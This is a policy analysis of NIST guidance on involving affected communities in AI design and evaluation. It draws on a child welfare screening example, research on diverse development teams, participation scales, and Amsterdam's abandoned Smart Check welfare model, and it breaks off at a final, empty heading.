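# Involving affected communities in the design and evaluation of AI

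## What NIST recommends, and why

Some child welfare agencies in the United States use software to help screen allegations of child maltreatment. When someone reports a family, a caseworker consults the tool and the agency decides whether to investigate. The caseworker is the tool's user, but the family comes under scrutiny and may, at worst, lose a child to foster care. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy organisation, gave this example to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The ACLU (2021) used it to show that the people who use a system may see it very differently from the people it is used to assess.

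Families in this position are an affected community, a group of people whose lives an AI system changes, whether or not they use it. "Stakeholder" is a broader term for anyone with an interest in the system, including the company that sells the screening tool, the agency that buys it, the caseworker and the family. An agency can therefore truthfully report that it has engaged stakeholders when it has spoken only to its own staff and its supplier.

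Methods of involving people differ in who takes part and who makes the decisions. Consultation means asking for people's views while the organisation keeps the decision. Participatory design, which began in workplace labour movements, lets the people affected help make the design decisions. User-centred design involves only users. The difference between users and affected people may be slight in a workplace, since the workers who operate a new system are often the people whose jobs it changes. It is large in child welfare, where a designer could follow user-centred design fully, interviewing every caseworker in the county and testing each screen with them, without ever meeting a parent.

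Three NIST publications discuss involving affected communities: a 2022 report on bias, a risk management framework from January 2023, and an online companion to that framework. All three are ambiguous about whether to involve the caseworkers or the families.

### The argument of SP 1270

NIST published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) as Special Publication 1270 (SP 1270). It divides AI bias into statistical, human and systemic kinds, where systemic bias is the bias of institutions and societies. Developers mostly work on statistical bias, by making datasets more representative or adjusting the algorithm. Schwartz and colleagues consider this work vital but incomplete. Adjusting a screening model, for example, will not show its developers that the agency using it already investigates some neighbourhoods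 more readily than others.

Schwartz and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders mainly because they may know things the developers don't. Technology that looks harmless to one group "may be deemed disastrous by others", and developers may not foresee how different groups will game a product once it is released. Early testing catches some of these effects, but they depend on the setting and change over time, so people who know the setting have to help find them. Schwartz and colleagues add that this need not be expensive, though it takes deliberate planning.

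*A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), the first public draft of the report, included two cases in which someone other than the developers noticed a fault. The Gender Shades project found that facial recognition systems did badly on types of face missing from their training data, which the teams that built the systems had not noticed. In the second case, university admissions officials warned of racial bias in a tool that scored applicants, although the study behind this case relied on a small number of interviews. Both cases support the claim that developers miss things, but the people who caught the faults were researchers and professional users. It is reasonable to infer that families, tenants or job applicants would catch still other faults, but these cases don't show it directly.

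In section 3.3.1, on the challenges of human factors, Schwartz and colleagues conclude that relying on downstream professionals to govern automated processes "is not a viable approach". They note that experts who work with a system have rarely helped design it. These experts may rely on its output because it looks objective, or use that output to cover for their own biases. Developers, in turn, may assume that the experts' methods are better validated than they are. If Schwartz and colleagues are right, having caseworkers check the tool for mistakes is not an adequate substitute for hearing from families.

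The report's firmest recommendation on engagement is in the same section. Organisations often test systems in idealised conditions and then use them in ways nobody planned, and each new setting brings new risks. Schwartz and colleagues therefore "strongly" recommend engaging the communities that a system may affect "before the decision is made to build the AI system". Once an agency has signed a contract for a screening tool, for example, parents can still object to its wording or threshold, but it is too late to argue that the agency should spend the money on something else.

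In Section 3.3.2, Schwartz and colleagues recommend algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured accounts of what a system may do to people and what the organisation will do about it. They warn against carrying one out only at the start of a long project, since goals and outcomes change, and note that the technology group under assessment may have undue influence over how the assessment is built or used. They also recommend engaging with many kinds of stakeholder and give advice on diversity within development teams. Finally, they suggest that the organisation write down the assumptions it made in designing a decision system and compare each one with the expectations of the groups the system will affect. In the child welfare case, the organisation might assume that a family's past contact with social services indicates danger, while parents might say it indicates that they once asked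 for help.

The section ends with human-centred design, where the ambiguity about users becomes apparent. Schwartz and colleagues take the method from an international standard, ISO 9241-210:2019. A project team defines the context in which people will use the system, works out the requirements of users and of the organisation, develops a design, evaluates it, and repeats the cycle as needed. The process centres on users throughout. Schwartz and colleagues group user-centred design, participatory design and several related methods, saying that all have "key similarities" and aim at designs that benefit people. That is true in general terms, but it leaves out the difference that matters most to the family.

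In this account, however, the context of use extends to the wider society around a system, and a generous reader could include families in that. Designers would then study families as part of the setting, which is less than having them take part. SP 1270 also uses the word "user" inconsistently. In a later passage on recourse, the "users" who appeal against unfavourable decisions include people whom a lender has refused credit. In the ACLU's vocabulary, those people are the affected community and the lender is the user.

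Schwartz and colleagues list participatory design and multi-stakeholder approaches among the important measures for reducing bias. They also caution that "none of these practices individually or in concert are a panacea against bias" and that each has its own pitfalls.

### What critics asked for, and what changed

NIST took public comments on the draft from June to September 2021, and the strongest objections were about who it left out. The ACLU observed that the draft referred broadly to stakeholders but named only end users, practitioners, subject matter experts and professionals from law and social science, omitting affected communities. The ACLU asked NIST to name these communities as key stakeholders throughout a system's life and to involve them meaningfully in writing its forthcoming risk management framework. It wanted them to take part in decisions at every stage, including whether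 to adopt a tool at all, which is participation rather than consultation in the terms used above.

The ACLU also argued that an algorithm a government agency uses to make decisions contains policy choices, and that in a democracy the public should be able to examine and dispute those choices. This argument would hold even if the developers had foreseen every harm, so it is a stronger ground for involving families than the one in SP 1270, though it applies less directly to a private firm's product.

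The other notable comment, the *Comment of 20 Civil Rights and Community-Based Organizations* (2021), went further. Its signatories, who included the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Legal Aid Society of New York City, argued that technical causes account for only a small part of the harm AI does. Their main example was policing. Crime data record where police have looked for crime, so heavily policed neighbourhoods are over-represented in the data and the software sends police back to them. The signatories argued that the technical remedy, a more balanced dataset, would not solve this, because no unbiased dataset of American policing exists and better sampling would merely automate an old inequality. They therefore wanted to settle whether anyone should build this technology at all before discussing measurement.

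The 20 organisations were a little hard on NIST in claiming that the draft failed to answer this. Schwartz and colleagues had written in 2021 that developers should reject some systems outright, such as those that are fraudulent, pseudoscientific or built on spurious correlations. But these are all defects in the tool, and the organisations were concerned about tools that work as designed and do harm because of who uses them and on whom. The passage on rejection offered little guidance on those.

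The final 2022 version kept the sentence that the ACLU had criticised, so affected communities are still missing from the list of people whose involvement may be necessary. It also added two recommendations on engagement. The first, in a new section on human factors, is to engage communities before deciding to build. The second is to compare an organisation's assumptions with the expectations of affected groups. Schwartz and colleagues report that they worked insights from the public comments into the whole document. They credit the comments with a new passage on how US law treats bias, but they do not attribute either recommendation on engagement to the comments.

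The final text clearly acknowledges affected communities at the beginning of a project, as the ACLU wanted, but for the rest of the system's life it calls for engagement with "stakeholders", a broader term. Schwartz and colleagues recommend engaging communities early, which is the right time to raise the 20 organisations' question, but they leave the organisation free to hear a community's objections and build the system anyway.

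### The AI Risk Management Framework and the Playbook

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part that organisations apply, is a numbered list of outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers a system's context and likely impacts, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response to identified risks.

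NIST addresses engagement mainly in Govern 5.1. This outcome calls for organisations to have policies and practices to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate" feedback from people outside the team that built the system or put it into use. The feedback concerns "potential individual and societal impacts related to AI risks". Integrating feedback means acting on it, so collecting it is not enough. The outcome is much less specific about who should give the feedback, since consultants and colleagues in the legal department are also external to the team.

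NIST narrows this in the companion Playbook, which suggests actions for each outcome. Under *Govern*, the first function, the suggestions for 5.1 include engagement with "individuals and communities that may experience negative impacts". But this is one of several mechanisms that a policy "could include". The list also has human-centred design, user experience research, ways to seek redress for faulty outputs, and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report faults). An organisation could adopt two or three of these without engaging any affected community.

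Two further outcomes extend engagement to impact assessment and evaluation. Map 5.2 calls for practices and personnel to support "regular engagement with relevant AI actors", and for the organisation to integrate and document what it learns about positive, negative and unanticipated impacts. Whether this covers the family depends on what an AI actor is. The executive summary of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) uses a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which describes AI actors as "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle". A parent under investigation hardly fits this definition. In the Playbook's advice on impact assessments, however, NIST counts potentially affected communities among the AI actors whose perspectives an assessment may include. An organisation can therefore find support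 in NIST's own text for either a narrow or a broad reading of Map 5.2.

Measure 1.3 is clearer about whom to consult, but the duty to consult them is weaker. It covers regular assessments of a system, which should involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not its front-line developers. NIST explicitly lists affected communities among the people the organisation should consult, along with domain experts, users and outside AI actors. But the organisation is to consult them only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which means the amount of risk its own leaders have decided to accept. This condition is sensible because resources are limited and a spam filter doesn't need to be evaluated by a panel of citizens. However, the organisation whose system is being assessed also judges how risky the system is, and so whether it needs to consult anyone.

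Suppose the child welfare agency took Govern 5.1 seriously anyway and read the related outcomes broadly. NIST advises engaging people from the commissioning of a system to the end of its life, so the agency's work would look roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the agency would do | Relevant outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Before commissioning | Bring together families and community organisations, tell them what the exercise is for, and ask whether the project should go ahead. Put their views into an impact assessment that informs the decision. | Govern 5.1, Govern 4.2 |
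| Design | Draw requirements for the system from the people concerned. Give the development team the feedback that the agency has weighed and ruled on. | Map 1.6, Govern 5.2 |
| Testing | Consult affected communities on the assessment. Let outside parties try the system and report faults. | Measure 1.3, Govern 4.3, Govern 5.1 |
| Operation | Keep open a channel for reports of harm, a way to contest results and a way to opt out. Meet regularly with the people concerned and record what they report. | Govern 1.5, Map 5.2 |
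| Retirement | Go on taking feedback until the system is out of use. Withdraw it early if the agency cannot reasonably reduce its risks. | Govern 5.1, Govern 5.2 |

NIST advises giving this work to staff who know participatory and qualitative methods and can translate participants' input for a technical audience. It also advises organisations to be open about an engagement's purpose, because engagement that only consults people can become "participation washing", which means presenting a process as participatory when participants have little influence.

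Under Govern 5.2, the design team receives "adjudicated" feedback, meaning that somebody has already decided which parts of it count. The outcome does not specify who decides. If the project's own manager does, a parent's objection may never reach the engineers, even though the agency has followed the procedure.

These recommendations are all voluntary, so an agency can ignore Govern 5.1 without breaking any rule. Schwartz and colleagues disclaim any legal force for SP 1270, and NIST describes the AI RMF as voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Playbook* says in its introduction that organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them.

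### The federal duty to consult

For a time, federal agencies had firmer instructions to involve affected communities. In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, which set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. Where rights were at stake, agencies had to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, on the design, development and use of the system, and use their feedback to inform decisions. Agencies still made the decisions themselves, but consultation was mandatory and included the right people.

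The budget office replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which still includes consultation among its minimum practices, now for AI classed as high-impact. Agencies are to seek feedback from end users and the public, and the heading of the practice no longer mentions "affected communities." An agency could still seek out families as members of the public, but it could also interview its own caseworkers, post a general request for comments, and make no particular effort to reach the people the system is used to assess. The ACLU had pointed out the same gap in NIST's draft four years earlier. Neither memorandum governs a county child welfare office, since both apply only to federal agencies.

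### The order to revise the framework

The AI RMF is under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommends that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides dated 27 March 2026, listed the revised framework as upcoming work. In August 2026 the framework's web pages still carried a notice that a revision was in progress, and NIST intended to update the Playbook afterwards.

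NIST has renamed its general page on AI to match the term US agencies have used since autumn 2026. The page, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last modified on 30 September 2026 and still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Version 1.0 is therefore the text organisations have to work with.

The instruction names diversity language, so the passages in Govern 3 and Map 1.2 that use it are plainly at risk. Under Govern 3, organisations should prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", and its first outcome is that a diverse team should inform decisions about risk. Under Map 1.2, the people who establish a system's context should be demographically diverse.

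The instruction does not mention stakeholder engagement. Govern 5.1, Govern 5.2, Map 5.2 and Measure 1.3 contain none of the words that NIST has to remove, so a literal revision would leave all four unchanged, but a less literal one might not. In its suggestions for Govern 5.1, NIST asks organisations to check that they have addressed feedback from "historically excluded populations", people with disabilities, older people and those with limited internet access. An editor looking for diversity language could well flag the first of these. The instruction covers only the framework, so it does not apply to SP 1270, a separate publication with a subsection entitled "Diversity, Equity & Inclusion".

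## What diverse development teams can and cannot do

In that subsection, Schwartz and colleagues also recommend changing who the developers are to remedy what developers fail to notice. An organisation can do this without consulting anyone outside it, which raises the question of how much of an affected community's contribution a diverse team can supply.

### The proposed mechanism

The argument for diverse teams is that a developer's background affects which problems come to mind, so developers with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same ones. A mixed team should notice more problems and fix them before they reach the public.

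Suppose two developers each have an even chance of missing a particular fault. If they always miss the same things, both miss it half the time, but if their oversights are unrelated, both miss it only a quarter of the time. The pair has this advantage even if neither developer is better than the other, but only if the one who notices the fault speaks up and the other listens.

Schwartz and colleagues illustrate the argument with two examples from Twitter. The old limit of 140 characters constrained some languages and cultures more than others, and the company raised it to 280. Later, an exercise by the company found that AI used to filter images disfavoured people with white hair and memes in non-Latin scripts. Schwartz and colleagues do not report who was on either team, so the examples show only that a mixed team might have caught these faults. An older engineer, for instance, or one who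 reads Arabic, might have spotted the second problem sooner. Schwartz and colleagues also cite research in which developers with similar demographic backgrounds made similar misjudgements.

The neighbouring passage on stakeholders is more cautious. It says that using staff demographics to find problems in a development culture "is not sufficient and may not be fair", because finding a system's effects may take time and the involvement of end users, practitioners and outside experts. It doesn't explain why the practice may be unfair. One plausible reading is that it gives the few employees from a minority group the extra job of detecting bias, and the blame when they miss some.

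Govern 3.1, the AI RMF's outcome on diverse teams, lists demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds as examples of diversity. An organisation could therefore partly meet it by adding a lawyer and a sociologist to a team of engineers from similar backgrounds.

In the Playbook, NIST suggests hiring policies for demographic and professional diversity. It also says managers should give staff the resources they need and let them raise concerns without fear of reprisal. NIST warns that, without commitment from senior leaders, unstated organisational incentives can override the benefits of a diverse team. For example, if the supplier of a child welfare tool rewards its engineers for delivering on time, an engineer who notices that the model penalises families for having once asked for help has a reason to keep quiet.

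### A test with 400 engineers

NIST's references for Govern 3.1 include a field experiment that tests part of this mechanism. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each build an algorithm to predict people's mathematical performance from biographical details of the kind found on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people. Roughly 80% of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp and did the task as graded homework. The rest were freelancers. The data came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew everyone's actual scores.

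A computer assigned each engineer individually to one of four conditions, according to the experiment's registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's *Biased Programmers?* (2019):

| Condition | Training data | Additional help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Sample skewed against women | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
| Reminder | Sample skewed against women | A note that the data might be biased |
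| Technical guidance | Sample skewed against women | The same note, plus a short paper on correcting for skewed samples |

The researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy within each condition. To measure bias, they compared the predictions with the real scores. They also fed the algorithms pairs of candidates identical except for gender, so any gap between the two predictions could come only from gender.

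Most of the bias came from the training data. Engineers with the representative sample produced less biased predictions, and about a third of this benefit came from the engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when their data were good. The reminder made algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing the variance of their predictions. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

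Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. This counts against the expectation that an individual recruit will make a model fairer. The result is less informative about Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5% of the sample, or some 20 people across four conditions.

However, the engineers' errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. Men were more likely to share errors with other men than with women, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of two men.

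Some invented numbers show why. Suppose each engineer's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and so a variance of 100. If the correlation between two engineers' errors is *r*, the variance of their averaged prediction is

(100 + 100 + 2 × *r* × 100) / 4 = 50 × (1 + *r*).

For two similar engineers with a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 90, which gives a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. For two dissimilar engineers with a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 60 and the standard deviation is about 7.7 points. The dissimilar pair's typical error is nearly a fifth smaller, although all the engineers are equally good.

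Now suppose that every engineer's model was trained on the same skewed data and also underrates women by 5 points. The average of the two models then underrates women by 5 points too, whoever built them. Averaging cancels only the errors that the models don't share, so a mixed pair can be more accurate overall without being any fairer to women.

Readers can easily confuse these two results. VentureBeat, a technology news site, misinterpreted the paper and later corrected its headline and text, but the corrected article still concludes that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases". The experiment supports a narrower claim about repeated errors. Even that gain requires someone to combine separately built models, as the researchers did in their analysis, and a team that builds one model together does not do this kind of averaging.

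The experiment was also run in 2019, before AI systems could write much of this code. Two engineers who accept the same system's suggestions may well share its errors, whatever their backgrounds. That would reduce the benefit of pairing them, but this is a conjecture the experiment could not test.

### Two ways a mixed team could help

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) argue in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* that this experiment left little room for diversity to help. They distinguish two ways diversity could help.

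The first, which they call the cognitive pathway, is that members of a mixed team know different things. This pathway works only if people from different social groups also differ in relevant knowledge and can use it in the task. An engineer who grew up in foster care may know why families contact social services, but can hardly use that knowledge when someone else has already chosen what to predict and how to score it. Cowgill's engineers were in that position because the researchers had fixed the prediction task, the measure of success and the variables, and had even obscured the variables' names.

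The other is the information elaboration pathway, which concerns how a group shares and examines what its members know. It can help even when no member has unusual knowledge. People in a homogeneous group tend to assume that their colleagues already have the same information, so they don't mention it. They also keep disagreements to themselves and trust one another's claims too readily. Visible differences weaken these habits, partly because people expect those unlike them to think differently. This pathway depends on group discussion, so it could not operate among Cowgill's engineers, who worked alone.

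Fazelpour and De-Arteaga are right that the null result does not refute either pathway. They also concede that the set-up resembles many real workplaces, where engineers receive a problem that others have defined. There, diversity among the engineers may achieve little, and the organisation would do better to seek it among the people who define the problem. For example, one healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs as a proxy for their medical needs. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because of racial disparities in access to care and spending, and could have done so even if an engineer had predicted costs perfectly.

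Even in groups that talk and have real choices to make, diversity does not guarantee benefits. Mixed groups can reach better answers while feeling less comfortable and taking longer to agree. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report that meta-analyses of social diversity and task performance give mixed results, from positive to slightly negative. Benefits are more likely where power is fairly equal and leaders support people from marginalised groups. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also cite an analysis of three decades of American doctoral dissertations, in which students from underrepresented groups were more likely to innovate but their new ideas did less to help them win academic posts. A company that hires a few people from such groups to improve its products, but changes nothing else, may be setting them up to fail.

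### Newer evidence from teams

Two studies from 2026 look at people working together on open-ended tasks. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) randomly paired 54 software students and asked the 27 pairs to prioritise 24 proposed features for a bank's AI lending system. Eight features promoted fair treatment, such as considering other data for customers with a short credit history. Eight risked discrimination, such as flagging applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny, and eight were neutral. The researchers later sorted the pairs by whether at least one member identified as LGBTQIA+.

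| Average per pair | With an LGBTQIA+ member (13 pairs) | Without (14 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory features rejected, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Fair features rejected or discriminatory ones given top priority, out of 16 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The title overstates these results. The pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member rejected more of the discriminatory features but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones, and the two groups made outright mistakes at almost the same rate. Magalhães and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was too small. They also counted a pair as diverse if both members were LGBTQIA+, so the study cannot separate the effect of a difference within the pair from the effect of having an LGBTQIA+ member.

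De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people on four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal for *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*. One project was developing sign language translation. A participant said that having a deaf person in the project "completely changed the way we worked", and another said that a deaf colleague led the team to reconsider its interaction design. A third participant's team revised a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes patches of skin to lose colour.

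These cases fit the cognitive pathway well, since the knowledge was specific and the teams were free to act on it. But they are participants' own accounts from a single company, and no participant described a drawback. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that the topic may have encouraged favourable answers.

*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), a case study with practitioners, lists "homogeneous team composition" as a warning sign of bias. It separately lists a failure to consider the diversity of the people who use a system or are affected by it. Listing them separately makes sense, because a team can overlook or consult the families in a child welfare case whether or not its own members are diverse.

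### Why staff cannot stand in for a community

NIST's framework calls for feedback from outside the development team, whatever the team's composition (Govern 5.1). NIST also says that consulting external people may be necessary when a team lacks a range of lived experience (Govern 3.1). Taken as a whole, the framework does not support reading Govern 3.1 to mean that a sufficiently diverse team need not consult anyone.

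Suppose the supplier of the child welfare tool hires the engineer who grew up in foster care. The engineer's knowledge is valuable but partial, because it comes from the child's side of one family's case, some years ago. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga make a related point using standpoint theory, a school of feminist philosophy which holds that marginalised people can come to understand institutions better than those who benefit from them. Belonging to a marginalised group makes this understanding more likely, but gaining it also takes active engagement with the issues. Treating the understanding as automatic assumes that everyone in the group thinks alike.

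The engineer's lack of authority is a more serious problem, and more knowledge would not solve it. The families did not choose this engineer and cannot instruct or replace the engineer, as the employer can. The ACLU wanted affected communities to take part in deciding whether to adopt a tool at all, and no employee can make that decision on their behalf. An engineer who privately thinks that nobody should build the tool is also badly placed to say so, because the engineer is employed to build it.

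People on a development team can act on what they notice, which outsiders often cannot do. An engineer sees the data, attends the meetings and may be able to get a variable removed the same week. A parent at a consultation may see only a finished screen, and the agency can ignore the parent's comments. Much of a system's design also consists of small choices that no consultation would cover.

How far the reply holds depends on the engineer's position in the company. Under Govern 4.1, NIST recommends "effective challenge", in which experts question important design decisions and have the authority and stature to change them. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers. A junior engineer hired to diversify the team may have neither that authority nor that protection. An engineer with both could get a great deal fixed, and would probably understand what parents said at a consultation better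 than most colleagues would. But if the parents objected to a variable that the engineer thought harmless, the engineer's childhood in care would not give the company grounds to overrule them.

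## How much say participants get

An agency can invite parents to a meeting without giving them any more authority than the engineer had. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to describe how much say an exercise gives people. It reviews nine traditions of participation, including participatory design, citizens' deliberation and the mathematical study of voting, and identifies four questions common to them.

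### From being consulted to owning the project

Projects differ in why they involve people, whom they involve, what is open to decision, and how people take part. Some organisers expect participation to produce a better result, though "better" may mean a system that meets people's needs or one that brings its designers more profit or legitimacy. Others think people have a right to take part whatever the effect on the product. Participatory designers seek out the people a decision will affect, while organisers of deliberative panels often draw a random sample. The decision may be about the wording on a screen or whether the system should exist, and people may take part through anything from a survey to months of discussion.

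Participants' say ranges from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. Organisers who consult people ask for their preferences, for example by having parents rank three drafts of a notification letter. Organisers who include people let them debate options that someone else has drawn up, such as three risk thresholds. In a collaboration, parents help draw up the options and the agency picks one. Parents own the project when they shape the procedure as well as the outcome, so they might decide against having a tool at all.

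A project can be more participatory on one question than on another. A panel of parents might meet every month for a year and still discuss only the letter. Delgado and colleagues do not argue that every project should aim for ownership. Their framework describes kinds of participation, and a team can use it to say which kind it is offering.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is near the ownership end of the scale. It asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record phrases, used the recordings to build speech recognition, and set licence terms meant to keep the data under Māori control. Te Hiku Media belongs to the speakers' community and could have chosen to build something else or nothing, though the speakers did not each run the project.

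### Participation washing

The word "participation" can cover activities in which participants have no say. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of participation. Participation as work includes labelling images for a dataset and solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It improves AI systems, often without the workers' consent or any pay. Participation as consultation consists of short, occasional exercises such as workshops. Participation as justice means long-term partnerships, with frequent contact and benefits for both sides. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies selling machine learning products can sustain such partnerships.

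Participation washing, the pretence of influence that NIST warns against, also includes using people for unpaid or unrecognised work. Sloane and colleagues describe it as passing off work or consultation as justice. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) connect this concern to Sherry Arnstein, whose "ladder" of citizen participation is the model for many later scales. Arnstein called participation without redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" that lets those in charge claim they considered every side.

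NIST's warning about consultation should be applied with care. Consultation is misleading when organisers' claims don't match what participants could change, so judging a case requires knowing both. For example, a hospital that surveys patients about font sizes, and calls this a survey, hasn't misled them.

### What projects offer in practice

Delgado and colleagues applied their four questions to 80 research papers that described using participatory methods to design AI.

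| Question | Common answers (projects out of 80) | Rare answers (projects out of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Why are people involved? | To improve the user experience (80); to fit the system to their preferences and values (52) | To shape the system's scope and purpose (8) |
| Who are they? | People the project leads chose (74) | People reached through an established relationship with a community (6); community members involved throughout (3) |
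| What is open to decision? | The user interface (80) | The type of model, its inputs, its objective or its thresholds (8); whether to use AI (0) |
| What form does it take? | Surveys, interviews, role play and similar methods (68) | Repeated engagement with the same people (18); early discussion of the participatory process itself (0) |

Most of this is consultation on narrow points. A project that participants had talked out of using AI would probably not have produced a paper on AI design, which may explain the zero for ruling out AI. It is harder to explain why only one project in ten gave participants any input into the model, the part of the system that makes the predictions.

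Interviews with 12 of the papers' authors suggest that many had wanted to do more. They described management targets, short grants and semester-long projects that left little time to build relationships. One said "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that a token exercise can use up people's time, strengthen whoever already dominates a community, and take the place of a more serious one. I think they are right about the examples they give.

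Some teams relied on stand-ins. In one educational project, teachers played the part of children. In another, on a counselling bot, actors trained to play patients helped explore what carers might need. One interviewee recruited colleagues whose backgrounds resembled those of the intended users, which is open to the same objection as asking an engineer who grew up in care to speak for families. Elsewhere, user researchers met the participants and relayed what they heard, so the engineers hardly spoke to the participants.

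A model can also stand in for participants. Some teams asked people to choose between pairs of options, trained a model on their choices, and let the model vote in their place. This spares people from voting many times a day, but the model doesn't change when their opinions do. In one project that allocated resources, participants began by favouring their own neighbourhoods, then started to think about poverty and other people's needs as they compared options. By the end, many had different priorities, and one interviewee compared modelling them to "trying to hit a moving target".

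A newer and larger collection looks more encouraging. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects and records the stages at which people took part. They took part most often in problem formulation, in 85 projects. People took part in evaluation in 57 projects, in model training in only 16, and in model development in only 9.

Around a tenth of the projects in each collection involved people in work on models. The collections differ in how often people helped define a project's purpose. About 65% of the atlas's projects involved people in formulating the problem, while 10% of the projects in Delgado's sample involved them to shape scope and purpose.

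Much of that gap probably comes from how the projects were selected. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed a way for affected people, community representatives or frontline practitioners to influence decisions. This excluded user testing without such influence, which is close to what many of Delgado's projects did. Mushkani also focused on public, civic and humanitarian work, added cases to broaden the coverage of governance, and searched mainly in English and German. Projects that report to a funder or have a communications team are easier to find. Practice may also have improved between 2023 and 2026, but these figures can't show whether it did, and Mushkani warns against treating them as a census. A project also counts under problem formulation whether participants decided what the problem was or attended one workshop about it.

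### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's development of Smart Check shows what happens when the people consulted object to the whole idea, which neither collection does. Smart Check was a model to score applications for social assistance and select those that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations into applications find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and catch more errors. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the model and reconstructed its history in an investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

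The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups, already advised the city on behalf of benefit recipients. According to the city's account on Open Research Amsterdam, the Smart Check team gave the council a detailed presentation in late 2021 on the model's purpose, data, variables and bias analysis, and asked for its formal advice. Two more meetings followed.

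In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. Its members argued that treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory. They considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, took more care over personal data, and continued the project. By then the council had stopped engaging with it. In May 2022 the team's own test showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. The team adjusted the weights in the training data until the gap had almost closed, and in 2023 it ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications.

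The pilot measured how many applications the model flagged, how often a flagged application deserved investigation, and whether wrong flags were spread evenly across groups. Accounts of the result conflict. Lighthouse Reports, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, found that investigations mostly rose, while the share that proved justified barely changed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and the bias by nationality was now against Dutch applicants. The city reported that the model apparently outperformed the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better supported because they published detailed figures that the city had computed for them. But the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two side by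 side.

Even if the pilot had shown that the model was accurate and even-handed, it would not have resolved one of the council's objections, that processing every applicant's data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. Lighthouse Reports adds in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that political pressure had been mounting. The council had asked for this outcome 20 months earlier, but the pilot's results contributed more to it than the council's advice did.

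The city has a reasonable defence. The council's role was advisory, and the team did change the model in response to its criticism. In its Algorithm Register entry, under *Researchworthiness*, the city stressed that staff would check every flagged application and that a different employee would make the final decision. The city's tests also found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, so dropping the model did not give applicants a fair process. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have backed Smart Check because the group had "too much emotion" about the benefit system. His explanation is the weakest part of the defence, since the council gave specific reasons and the city acted on one of them.

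The consultation was probably not participation washing. The council had real influence over the variables, and the city openly reports that the council wanted the project stopped. The publicity comes closer to participation washing, because the short summary of Goelzer (2024), in *Slimme Check*, which describes the city's article, credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm" and omits its advice to stop. Someone who read only the summary would think the council was a contributor to Smart Check rather than an opponent.

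### What would give participants more say

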